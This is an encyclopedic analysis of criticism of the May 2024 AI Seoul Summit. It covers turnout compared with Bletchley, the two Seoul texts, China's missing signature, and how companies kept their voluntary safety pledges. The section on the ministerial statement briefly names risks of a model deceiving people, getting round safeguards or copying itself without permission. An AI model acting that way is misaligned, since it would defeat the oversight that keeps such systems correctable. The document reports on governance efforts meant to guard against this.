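# Criticism of the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024

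## The Bletchley summit and the warnings of low turnout in Seoul

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence, on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was the second in a series, after a summit six months earlier at Bletchley Park in England. Most criticism of the Seoul meeting compares it with Bletchley. Seoul had fewer famous guests, its heads of government met only by video, and China, which had signed the Bletchley statement, did not sign the one in Seoul. Some commentators concluded that the effort to coordinate governments on AI safety was fading, and one pronounced it dead before the summit opened. Defenders replied that the hosts had always planned a small meeting, and they pointed to its results, above all safety pledges from 16 AI companies.

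### What happened at Bletchley

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss frontier AI. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts attendance at about 150 ministers, executives, academics and civil society representatives. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, together with some narrower systems that could do harm. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because their makers fail to control them. The declaration set no rules, but its signatories promised to study the risks together, build their own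 national policies and meet again in 2024.

The summit also produced more practical results. Governments backed an international scientific report on AI risk, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) traced the idea to the UN's climate science panel. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Sunak said that until then, only the companies building new models had tested them for safety. In a smaller session on the second day, ten governments, the EU and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed on a plan for testing models before release (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023).

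Under that plan, the companies made a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires and no regulator can enforce. Criticism that the summits relied too much on company goodwill began at Bletchley, where several participants thought such promises inadequate and suggested that governments would eventually have to write them into law.

Media attention at Bletchley centred on the guests. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, mixed with some of their fiercest critics, and Musk held a public conversation with Sunak. China's signature was the diplomatic surprise. Sunak later said "Both were wrong" of the people who had told the organisers not to invite China and those who had said it would never agree to anything.

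But Bletchley had also struggled to attract world leaders. Less than two weeks before it opened, Bloomberg's *Sunak's AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) described a list "thin on world leaders". Joe Biden, Olaf Scholz and Justin Trudeau were not going, and Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only G7 leader besides Sunak who had accepted. Downing Street had to deny that foreign leaders were snubbing Sunak, according to LBC's *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit?* AFP's *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023) carried the official group photograph, which shows an American vice president, an Australian deputy prime minister, and economy ministers from France and Germany. Six months later, journalists remembered Bletchley as a gathering of everyone who mattered and judged Seoul by that standard.

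### The plan for a "mini summit"

The smaller scale of the second meeting was public knowledge from the first day of Bletchley. The UK government announced in *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) that South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months and France would host the next in-person one a year later. Coulter (2024), a Reuters journalist, reported in an analysis of 29 April 2024 that Sunak had also promised a summit every six months so that governments could keep up with the technology. The published text of Sunak's closing speech is vaguer, saying only that Korea and France would host summits "next year", but Bloomberg's reporters had described the same twice-yearly aim in October. Seoul roughly kept to the timetable, but the French summit slipped from late 2024 to February 2025.

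On the evening of 21 May, Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, would chair a leaders' session by video. It would last an hour and a half, according to The Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. Technology ministers would meet in person in Seoul the next day. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, observed that the organisers worked from the same invitation list as at Bletchley and again invited China only to the ministers' part. The leaders' session was small on both occasions, but in 2023 its members had travelled to a country house, with the press outside.

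The hosts also widened the agenda, which had been safety at Bletchley, to include innovation and "inclusivity", meaning a fair spread of AI's benefits among and within countries. At an industry event held before the summit by techUK, the British technology trade association, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented this as a deliberate choice. The UK government's published programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists energy use, effects on jobs, disinformation and bias as topics for the second half of the ministers' session.

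### Who was staying away

Three weeks before the summit opened, Coulter reported, citing unnamed sources, that far fewer leaders and ministers would attend than had gone to Bletchley. The Canadian and Dutch governments said they would not attend. The EU's three chief technology regulators, Margrethe Vestager, Thierry Breton and Vera Jourova, were not going either, though a spokesperson did not rule out the EU sending someone else. The US State Department said it would send representatives but did not name them. Google DeepMind welcomed the summit but would not confirm that it would attend. Geoffrey Hinton, the former Google researcher whose warnings about AI had made headlines, had declined his invitation.

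The stated reasons were mundane. Hinton had an injury that made flying difficult. Brazil was still undecided because it was hosting a G20 event the same week. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, had no particular objection to Seoul but was concentrating on the French summit. Canada and the Netherlands gave no explanation in Coulter's report, so theirs are the two cases that could suggest a loss of interest.

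Coulter also asked four outside experts for their views. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, expected little progress beyond Bletchley because countries had "radically different approaches". Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, said that policy debate had grown to include market concentration and environmental damage. Jack Stilgoe of University College London thought it inevitable that the technology would fall short of the hype. Linda Griffin of Mozilla said that no later meeting lives up to the first of its kind and that it might take several before the series found a rhythm. Only Griffin directly addressed turnout, and none of the four said that governments had stopped caring about AI safety.

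The British government replied to Coulter that Seoul would "build on the momentum of Bletchley Park" and deliver progress on safety, innovation and inclusivity, but it did not address the attendance figures. The hosts could have given a better reply by pointing to their announcement of November 2023, which had advertised a "mini" summit, because it is unfair to fault a meeting for being as small as its organisers said it would be. However, their other publicity had weakened that defence. Coulter wrote that the organisers had trailed an event comparable to Bletchley. The UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024) does not use the word "mini", and in it Donelan looked forward to repeating the "Bletchley effect".

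### From a short guest list to a dead movement

On the eve of the summit, the technology journalist Chris Stokel-Walker argued in Fast Company's *The global AI safety movement is already dead* that the reduced guest list was a sign that a united global movement for AI safety had died before it got started, which was a worse problem than weak branding. He mentioned the absence of Canada and the Netherlands and conceded that the "mini virtual" format partly explained it, but he argued that the broader push for a worldwide agreement was faltering.

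The experts quoted in the article did not fully support its headline. Igor Szpotakowski, who researches AI law at Newcastle University, called the meeting technical and low-key, and suggested that other leaders did not consider Britain and South Korea influential enough to bring them to the table. He added that political tensions had made regulation more regional, so nobody should expect breakthroughs from such events. Carissa Véliz, who works on AI ethics at Oxford, said the summit would mean nothing unless it led to action, and that "the jury's still out".

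Finally, Stokel-Walker cited a publication in *Science* by 25 prominent academics, which he described as an open letter warning that the world was doing too little to reach agreement on AI safety. The publication, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), was actually a policy paper arguing that AI capabilities were outrunning both safety research and government oversight. A first version dates from October 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and the text that *Science* published on 20 May 2024 does not mention attendance in Seoul. The paper counted the international discussions so far among "important initial steps" and then explained why such steps fell critically short.

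The paper called on governments to set requirements that take effect automatically when models reach certain capabilities, and to put the burden of proving safety on developers. It urged companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Until regulation was ready, companies should publish detailed "if-then" commitments stating which precautions they would take if a model showed a given dangerous ability. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), which announced the paper, compares the American AI safety institute's budget of $10 million a year with the US Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. It also quotes co-author Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who calls for strict regulation and rejects voluntary codes written by industry.

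The same press release is the source of a line from Philip Torr, an Oxford engineering professor and co-author, that it was time "to go from vague proposals to concrete commitments". In Stokel-Walker's article the line reads like a comment on a failing summit, but in the original Torr goes on to recommend the paper's proposals to companies and governments. This is a serious demand for more from the summits, but it came from people who were pressing governments harder than ever. Hinton, another co-author, missed Seoul because of an injury. In the same month he signed a call for governments to be ready to halt the development of dangerous systems, so his absence is poor evidence of waning concern.

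On 21 May, Capelouto (2024) attributed Torr's phrase to the *Science* publication itself in *The AI safety movement is waning*, a digest for the news site Semafor. The digest set Stokel-Walker's argument beside a column by the economist Tyler Cowen, reprinted in The Irish Times as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), which said May 2024 would be remembered as the month the AI safety movement died. The shared headline made the two pieces seem to describe the same event, but Stokel-Walker was writing about cooperation between governments, while Cowen was writing about the campaign, with roots in the effective altruism movement, to slow or restrict AI for fear of catastrophe. Cowen based his argument on US Senate plans that favoured AI research, rising stock markets and a rush of new products, and his column does not mention Seoul.

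### What low turnout could and could not show

The critics ran together at least five explanations for the thinner guest list, and these have quite different implications.

The mildest explanation for the low turnout is that sequels draw less notice. UKTN's *Seoul summit must spotlight AI inclusivity crisis* (2024) refers to the "curse of the sequel", and Allen and Adamson also thought lower attendance was to be expected at a mini summit. The low turnout fits this explanation, but it would have been much the same whether governments were keen on AI safety or bored by it, so it is poor evidence that they had lost interest.

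The absences also fit Szpotakowski's suggestion that the hosts lacked pull, though this explanation needs some care because Britain was a host both times. Before Bletchley, the political scientist Anand Menon told Bloomberg that the UK market was too small to give the country global clout. Just after it, the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (2023) raised the possibility that British influence in AI had already peaked. By May 2024 Sunak was also a weaker prime minister. If the hosts' standing explains the absences, a country could skip Seoul and still attend the Paris summit.

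The argument from regional regulation has good evidence behind it, but the guest list is not part of that evidence. EU ministers approved the AI Act on the day of the leaders' session, and Fortune (2024) reported that Colorado had just announced a law against algorithmic discrimination. However, regulation was already diverging at the time of Bletchley, when attendance was high, and ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* made this its main criticism of that summit. Since the divergence was present at both meetings, it cannot by itself explain why fewer people came to the second. Nor does a government show indifference to AI risk by passing its own AI law, and Stokel-Walker's remark that individual countries had "gotten on with regulating the tech" fits poorly with his headline.

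Attention in the wider debate had moved on to copyright, energy and market power, as Francine Bennett said. But none of the absentees in Coulter's report gave this as a reason for staying away, so the agenda is a better place than the turnout to look for the shift. The organisers had put energy and jobs on it, though the published programme has nothing on copyright or market concentration. This drew the opposite complaint, that new topics diluted the one thing that had made Bletchley distinctive. Allen and Adamson thought that objection had some merit.

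The remaining charge, that interest in safety had waned, is the most serious of the five and the one that attendance figures support least. Every absence that might count as evidence for it has at least one more ordinary explanation. Canada and the Netherlands, the two governments that had declined without giving a reason, come closest to testing the charge, and their involvement does not support it. Canada appears on the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) list of participants after all, and on the closing day the UK government named both countries among the signatories of the ministers' statement. The French plans were better evidence of waning interest. By July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington foreign policy institute, was warning that France had "deprioritized" the risks from frontier AI in favour of its own vision for AI governance.

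## What was agreed in Seoul and where China stood

The leaders met online on the evening of 21 May, and the ministers met in Seoul the following afternoon. Each group adopted its own text, and a different list of countries endorsed each one. Much of the confusion about how much the summit had shrunk, and about what China did there, comes from treating the two texts as one.

### The leaders' session and the Seoul Declaration

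Participants joined the video meeting by invitation. South Korean officials told reporters the day before that the hosts had invited the leaders of the G7, Australia and Singapore, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. The EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also took part, along with companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Samsung. The UK government programme said the hosts would ask some participants to report on how they were keeping their Bletchley promises. Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

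Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau joined by video and endorsed the leaders' text, according to a statement from his office. He also highlighted the C$50 million his government had set aside for a Canadian AI safety institute. Canada then sent a delegation to the ministers' session, so it took part on both days, contrary to the forecast that it would skip Seoul.

The text the leaders adopted, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), has nine short paragraphs. It describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals", backs the creation of more AI safety institutes and takes note of the companies' pledges. It also supports the G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers and calls for cooperation to protect democratic values, the rule of law and human rights. Nothing in it obliges a government to pass a law, spend money or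 meet a deadline. The most practical part is an annex on cooperation between the signatories' safety institutes, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

### The ministers' session and who was in the room

Lee Jong-ho, the South Korean science minister, and Michelle Donelan chaired the ministers' session at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology. The session was scheduled to last three hours and twenty minutes, according to the Asia Business Daily. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is more specific about the risks than the Bletchley Declaration, which had named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. It describes abilities that could pose severe risks if a model had them and nobody took precautions. A model might give meaningful help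 to "non-state actors", such as terrorist groups, in making or using chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out shared thresholds for such risks before the French summit and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing.

More governments adopted this statement than sent delegates to discuss it. The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors* reported 21 delegations at the session and 28 "countries" adopting the text, without explaining the difference. The 28 were 27 countries and the EU. For the 21, *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024), lists the main participants as 19 governments,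 including China's, plus the European Commission and the UN. *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024), a report by the Korean agency Yonhap carried by the Philippine News Agency, gives the same breakdown.

Eighteen of the countries in the room adopted the statement, together with the EU, but China and the UN did not. Nine countries that were not in the room also adopted it: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. They presumably approved the wording from their capitals or through diplomats, though the official accounts do not describe how. The UK government lists Italy as a participant in the summit as a whole, probably because it took part in the leaders' session.

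The Netherlands signed even though it is on neither the Japanese nor the British list of participants, so attendance is a poor measure of support.

Still, the critics who expected lower in-person attendance were right. Bletchley had drawn 28 countries in person, and the ministers' session in Seoul drew 19, about a third fewer. The British programme had described a session with representatives of 30 countries, so the organisers had not simply planned a smaller meeting. In *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*, published in China's state-run China Daily, Yang (2024) remarked on the smaller number of countries and the absence of chief executives from companies such as OpenAI and Tesla. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and Google DeepMind sent a vice president, Tom Lue.

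### Counting the signatures

Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, and ten signed the Seoul Declaration about six months later. The Seoul Declaration came from a small meeting of leaders, whereas the Bletchley Declaration came from the whole summit, so the lower number does not show that governments had withdrawn their support.

The Seoul Declaration should be compared with the smaller session on the second day of Bletchley, where governments and companies discussed testing. The UK government listed the participating governments as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with the EU. The same eleven parties adopted the Seoul Declaration. In the annex, the leaders referred to the outcome of that Bletchley session.

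The Seoul Ministerial Statement is the counterpart to the Bletchley Declaration. Brazil, China and Ireland are on the UK government's list of Bletchley signatories but not on the Seoul list, which adds Mexico and New Zealand. The other 25 countries and the EU signed both.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Small leaders' session | 10 countries and the EU | The same 10 countries and the EU |
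| Text of the wider group | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU |
| Countries present at the wider meeting | 28 | 19 |
| China | Attended and signed the wider text | Attended the wider meeting but did not sign |

Support on paper barely changed, with a net loss of one country from the wider group of signatories, even though far fewer ministers and officials travelled to Seoul. Among the countries that did not sign again, Brazil had its G20 event that week, and Ireland belongs to the EU, which signed. New Zealand also joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments were quietly dropping the subject. Because the text was non-binding, the 25 repeat signatures are weak evidence of how much these governments would do afterwards, but it was the critics who used participation as a measure of commitment.

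The change involving China matters far more than any other on the list because China has some of the world's leading AI developers. Counting each country equally obscures this.

### What China did

China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, attended the Bletchley summit, and China signed the declaration. Its role on the second day is less clear. Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants in the senior meeting, and VOA reported that China took no part in that day's talks. But the Chinese ministry said the next day that Wu had been present at a ministerial meeting, according to The Japan Times (2023). He was absent from the official handshakes and the group photograph, and Britain declined to say why it had not listed China. China was not a party to the testing plan.

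The hosts of the Seoul summit again left China out of the leaders' session, so it could not sign the Seoul Declaration, and its absence from that text is no evidence that Beijing had become less enthusiastic about the process. Asked about the decision, an official in the South Korean president's office told reporters that the hosts had mainly discussed inviting those who had attended the Bletchley summit. China had attended that summit, so the official must have meant its smaller session. The official's answer therefore leaves open why China was excluded from the smaller session, which the British government had not explained in 2023.

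China sent a delegation to Seoul, as it had to Bletchley, but this time it did not sign the ministers' statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* emphasises that China took part in person, with people from government, universities, civil society and companies, and that it "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety". The release looks forward to more such engagement but does not mention that China did not sign. Martyn Landi's report for the PA news agency, *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (2024), and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) both mention this, but neither gives a reason. Yang's report for China Daily does not mention the ministers' statement at all. *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024), from Trivium China's newsletter on Chinese technology policy, compared China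 to a guest who comes to the party but refuses to have fun.

No public explanation from Beijing, Seoul or London is known for why China did not sign the ministers' statement, so the reasons can only be guessed from the text. The references to human rights were probably not the obstacle, because China had accepted similar language at Bletchley. A more likely reason is that the statement was tied to the leaders' session, to which China had not been invited. The ministers wrote that they were building on priorities "discussed on day 1" of the summit, so China would have been endorsing the follow-up to a meeting it had not attended. Signing also involved more than it had at Bletchley, where governments agreed that the risks were real and worth studying together. The Seoul statement added plans to define severe risks jointly and to develop testing guidelines through safety institutes.

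China's missing signature was a setback because China no longer joined the United States and its allies in agreeing to a text about the most dangerous abilities of frontier models. It did not mean that China had withdrawn from international discussion of AI. Two months earlier, the UN General Assembly had adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI by consensus, and the leaders welcomed it in the Seoul Declaration. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

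Some later accounts misstate what China signed. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* correctly reports that China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, but adds that Chinese representatives signed the ministerial statement. The published list of signatories does not include China. The mistake makes the summit look more successful than it was, because it presents the one real loss since Bletchley, China's signature, as a diplomatic gain for South Korea.

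### Too little China, or too little said about it

At the ministers' session, Brian Tse spoke for those who wanted China closer to the centre of the process. Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety and governance organisation, argued for international "red lines", meaning risks that no country should tolerate. Governments would agree on the red lines, test continually for signs that a model was approaching one, and prepare shared responses for when it did. Those responses might include compulsory safety research and human oversight until developers could show that the model was safe. Tse said the testing had to cover the main centres of frontier AI development, so that the world would know if a developer anywhere was approaching a red line.

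Tse did not attack the summit, but the argument is a problem for the plan the leaders had agreed the night before. The plan provided for cooperation between safety institutes in ten countries and the EU but left out China, although there were potential partners there. Tse told the ministers that at least one major government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories in China were already testing models for cybersecurity risks and for ways around their safeguards.

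How much this weakens the Seoul agreements depends on their purpose. Most of the leading developers that signed commitments were based in countries that had also adopted the ministers' statement, and those governments could test models at home without China's help. Agreement may also come more easily among allies. But a model that can copy itself or help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous wherever it was made, so a warning system that does not cover Chinese laboratories has a large gap.

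Geoffrey Cain, who wrote a book on Chinese surveillance and is policy director of the Tech Integrity Project, told The Washington Times that democracies and authoritarian governments were struggling over who would control the most advanced AI and how they would use it. Cain thought voluntary pledges from companies would not solve a problem of that size. The newspaper summarized the critics' complaint as the summit's failure to deal with the use of AI as a weapon in this struggle. Daniel Pinkston, who teaches space and cyber security at Troy University, told the paper that authoritarian states had proved unexpectedly good at using new technologies to undermine democracies.

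The two Seoul texts support Cain's point about what the governments chose to discuss. The ministers' passage on chemical and biological weapons concerns non-state actors, and neither text deals with armies using AI or with governments using it to watch their own citizens. In a video address, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had warned the summit about both mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. However, the Bletchley Declaration did not cover these subjects either, so Cain's point applies to the whole series of summits rather than to a retreat in Seoul.

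It would also have been difficult to satisfy both camps at one meeting. Tse's proposal depends on Chinese laboratories and officials sharing what they know about dangerous models, and they would have little reason to do so at a summit organised around the threat from China. The hosts compromised by putting "democratic values" in the leaders' text, which China was never asked to sign, and leaving the phrase out of the ministers' text. China still did not sign the ministers' text, and the compromise did little to satisfy Cain.

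### Whether the wider agenda diluted safety

The complaint that innovation and inclusivity had diluted the agenda was based on the fact that plenty of international bodies already discussed the benefits of AI and their fair distribution. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson saw some merit in the complaint, but concluded in their assessment for CSIS that the summit had achieved its aim of keeping up the momentum from Bletchley. They thought the spread of safety institutes, and the agreement that these should cooperate, mattered more than the drop in attendance and news coverage.

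South Korea's ambitions give the complaint some support. Park Sang-wook, the president's chief adviser on science and technology, said beforehand that the summit would help the country become one of the world's top three AI powers. The ministers' statement encourages the use of low-power AI chips, which Yonhap's report described as part of South Korea's vision for its semiconductor industry. On the same day, the South Korean government held an AI Global Forum at the same site with mostly the same participants. The keynote speaker, AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, urged governments to regulate particular applications and not general-purpose technologies such as large language models. "Risks are a function of the application, not the technology," he said. His view comes close to rejecting the idea behind the Bletchley summit, where governments had treated the most capable models as a source of danger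 in themselves.

Safety still took up the largest share of the ministers' statement, with six numbered paragraphs compared with four for innovation and three for inclusivity. The safety paragraphs are also more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. The added themes were not new, since the Bletchley signatories had already written about "pro-innovation" regulation and the digital divide, but Seoul gave them more prominence. The ministers' statement also touches on copyright, which the published programme had left out, though only in a line about protecting intellectual property. Safety was therefore diluted mainly in the time and attention it received, as half of a short afternoon went to energy, jobs and disinformation.

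More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions had also criticised Bletchley's narrow focus. Their open letter called that summit "a missed opportunity" because it excluded workers and other people whom AI directly affects. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* reported this complaint alongside the leaders' promise in Seoul to include a wide range of groups in discussions of AI. The summit itself did little to fulfil this promise. The British list of participants has nine academic and civil society organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and Concordia AI, but no trade unions.

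## The companies' safety commitments and their record

Defenders of the summit mainly cited the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on the day of the leaders' session. The pledges were voluntary, but each company had to publish a document by a set date, so outsiders could check at least part of what it had promised.

### What the companies promised

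The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere of Canada; Mistral AI of France; Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu AI of China. Four more joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit. MLex (2025) identified them as the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

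*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), available in an online archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes": companies should manage the risks of their frontier models effectively, be accountable for doing so, and be suitably open with outsiders. To demonstrate this, each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the French summit, but the company itself makes the decision at almost every step.

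| Step | What the company promises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk (I) | To assess a model before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | The company, which should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
| Setting thresholds (II) | To define when a severe risk would be intolerable, and to monitor how close a model comes | The company, with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate" |
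| Reducing risk (III) | To explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds | The company |
| Stopping (IV) | Not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds | The company, on its own assessment of the remaining risk |
| Reporting (VII) | To be open about how it carries out its promises, unless that would add to the risk or reveal too much commercial information | The company, which should tell its government more "as appropriate" |

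In the remaining paragraphs, the companies commit to improving these methods, giving staff the responsibility and resources to apply them, and explaining how, "if at all", outsiders take part in the process.

Paragraph IV is the firmest promise in the document and does not contain the phrase "as appropriate". But it takes effect only at the thresholds that the companies set under paragraph II. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which shows how much depends on the wording of the thresholds. Suppose a new model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree to make a biological weapon. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared, that finding alone called for stronger safeguards. Meta defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable"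 a catastrophic scenario, so the same finding might not meet Meta's thresholds if another company's model already offered the same help.

The introduction also allows the signatories' approaches to all eight paragraphs to "evolve", as long as they announce the changes and give reasons. A company could argue that these terms let it revise even the promise to stop.

### The dispute over voluntary pledges

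Many others agreed with Geoffrey Cain, who told The Washington Times that company pledges could not solve so large a problem. *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, from the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, argued that companies could break the pledges without serious consequences, and that the pursuit of profit could erode safety practices even where managers meant well. The group accepted that safety campaigners had long wanted companies to adopt such policies, and that the Seoul pledges would largely achieve this if the companies followed through. But it wanted campaigners to put most of their effort into binding law, such as legal duties on the makers of AI chips and the cloud companies that rent them out.

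One reader of the newsletter, who had studied voluntary commitments in other industries, objected that breaking them has consequences. A company that abandons a public promise looks untrustworthy to regulators and its own staff, and may face claims of deceptive advertising or of misleading its shareholders. The reader added that voluntary measures had been the first step towards a law in many industries.

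Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and was also safety adviser to xAI, took a similar view in the UK government announcement, saying the pledges helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". In the same announcement, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it. Much of the dispute was therefore about when to regulate. In an interview that Landi (2024) reported in *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says*, Michelle Donelan argued that the government should wait until it had "a grip on the risks", or a law would be out of date on publication.

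The companies' record already gave reason to doubt that goodwill would be enough. By late April 2024, three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to testing before release had not yet given Britain's safety institute access to their models, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The magazine asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Technology experts and civil society groups who spoke to Computer Weekly wanted mandatory commitments and worried that narrow corporate interests dominated AI safety.

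The text requires a risk assessment before deployment, but no paragraph specifically covers a company's internal use of a powerful model, such as using it to develop the next one. A model that nobody outside the company has seen could still escape its developers' control or be stolen.

### Who published a framework

The deadline expired on 10 February 2025, the day the French summit opened. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original 16 companies and found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly met every part of the commitment. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, divides the same results into six companies that complied fully, four that complied partly and six that fell short.

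In December 2025, METR counted twelve of the 20 signatories as having published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. The other eight had not done so, ten months after the deadline. They were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, all among the original 16, and the later signatories MiniMax and 01.AI. The count is not entirely settled, because *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names only six companies as having broken the promise and does not mention IBM or Samsung.

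Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that none of the three Chinese signatories had published the safety framework it pledged at Seoul. In May 2024 the British government had presented Zhipu's signature as evidence that the pledges covered both of the world's leading AI powers. Seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, did sign domestic safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, and pledged to test their models before release. However, a Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations.

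Not every published framework contains the promise in paragraph IV to halt development and deployment. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Only Cohere had neither. By the end of 2025, fewer than a third of the signatories had put both parts of the promise into their own policies.

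### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, who work at or with the nonprofit SaferAI, examined the twelve frameworks in more detail. They based 65 criteria on risk management in older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, and weighted them by importance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one where it met the highest standard, and it scored lower for writing "may" than for writing "will". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

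The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard was deliberately demanding, as the older industries had decades to develop their methods. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. That makes it harder for companies to argue that nobody could yet write a stronger framework, although a practice that suits one company may not suit another.

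The Seoul text left companies some discretion, but it did state that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Yet every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. They did much better on the procedure for approving a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. The frameworks generally identify who will make the decision but not how much risk that person may accept. OpenAI's, for example, makes its leadership "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks".

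The study's scores are based on written promises, so they don't show how safely any company behaves. A careless company with a polished document could score higher than a careful company with a thin one. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a public summary of a model's abilities and tests. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

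### Google's missing report

The best-known complaint about a signatory's conduct is that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had not answered questions about whether the British or American safety institute had tested the model. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025). PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, published the letter. In an accompanying statement, Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treated such commitments as optional.

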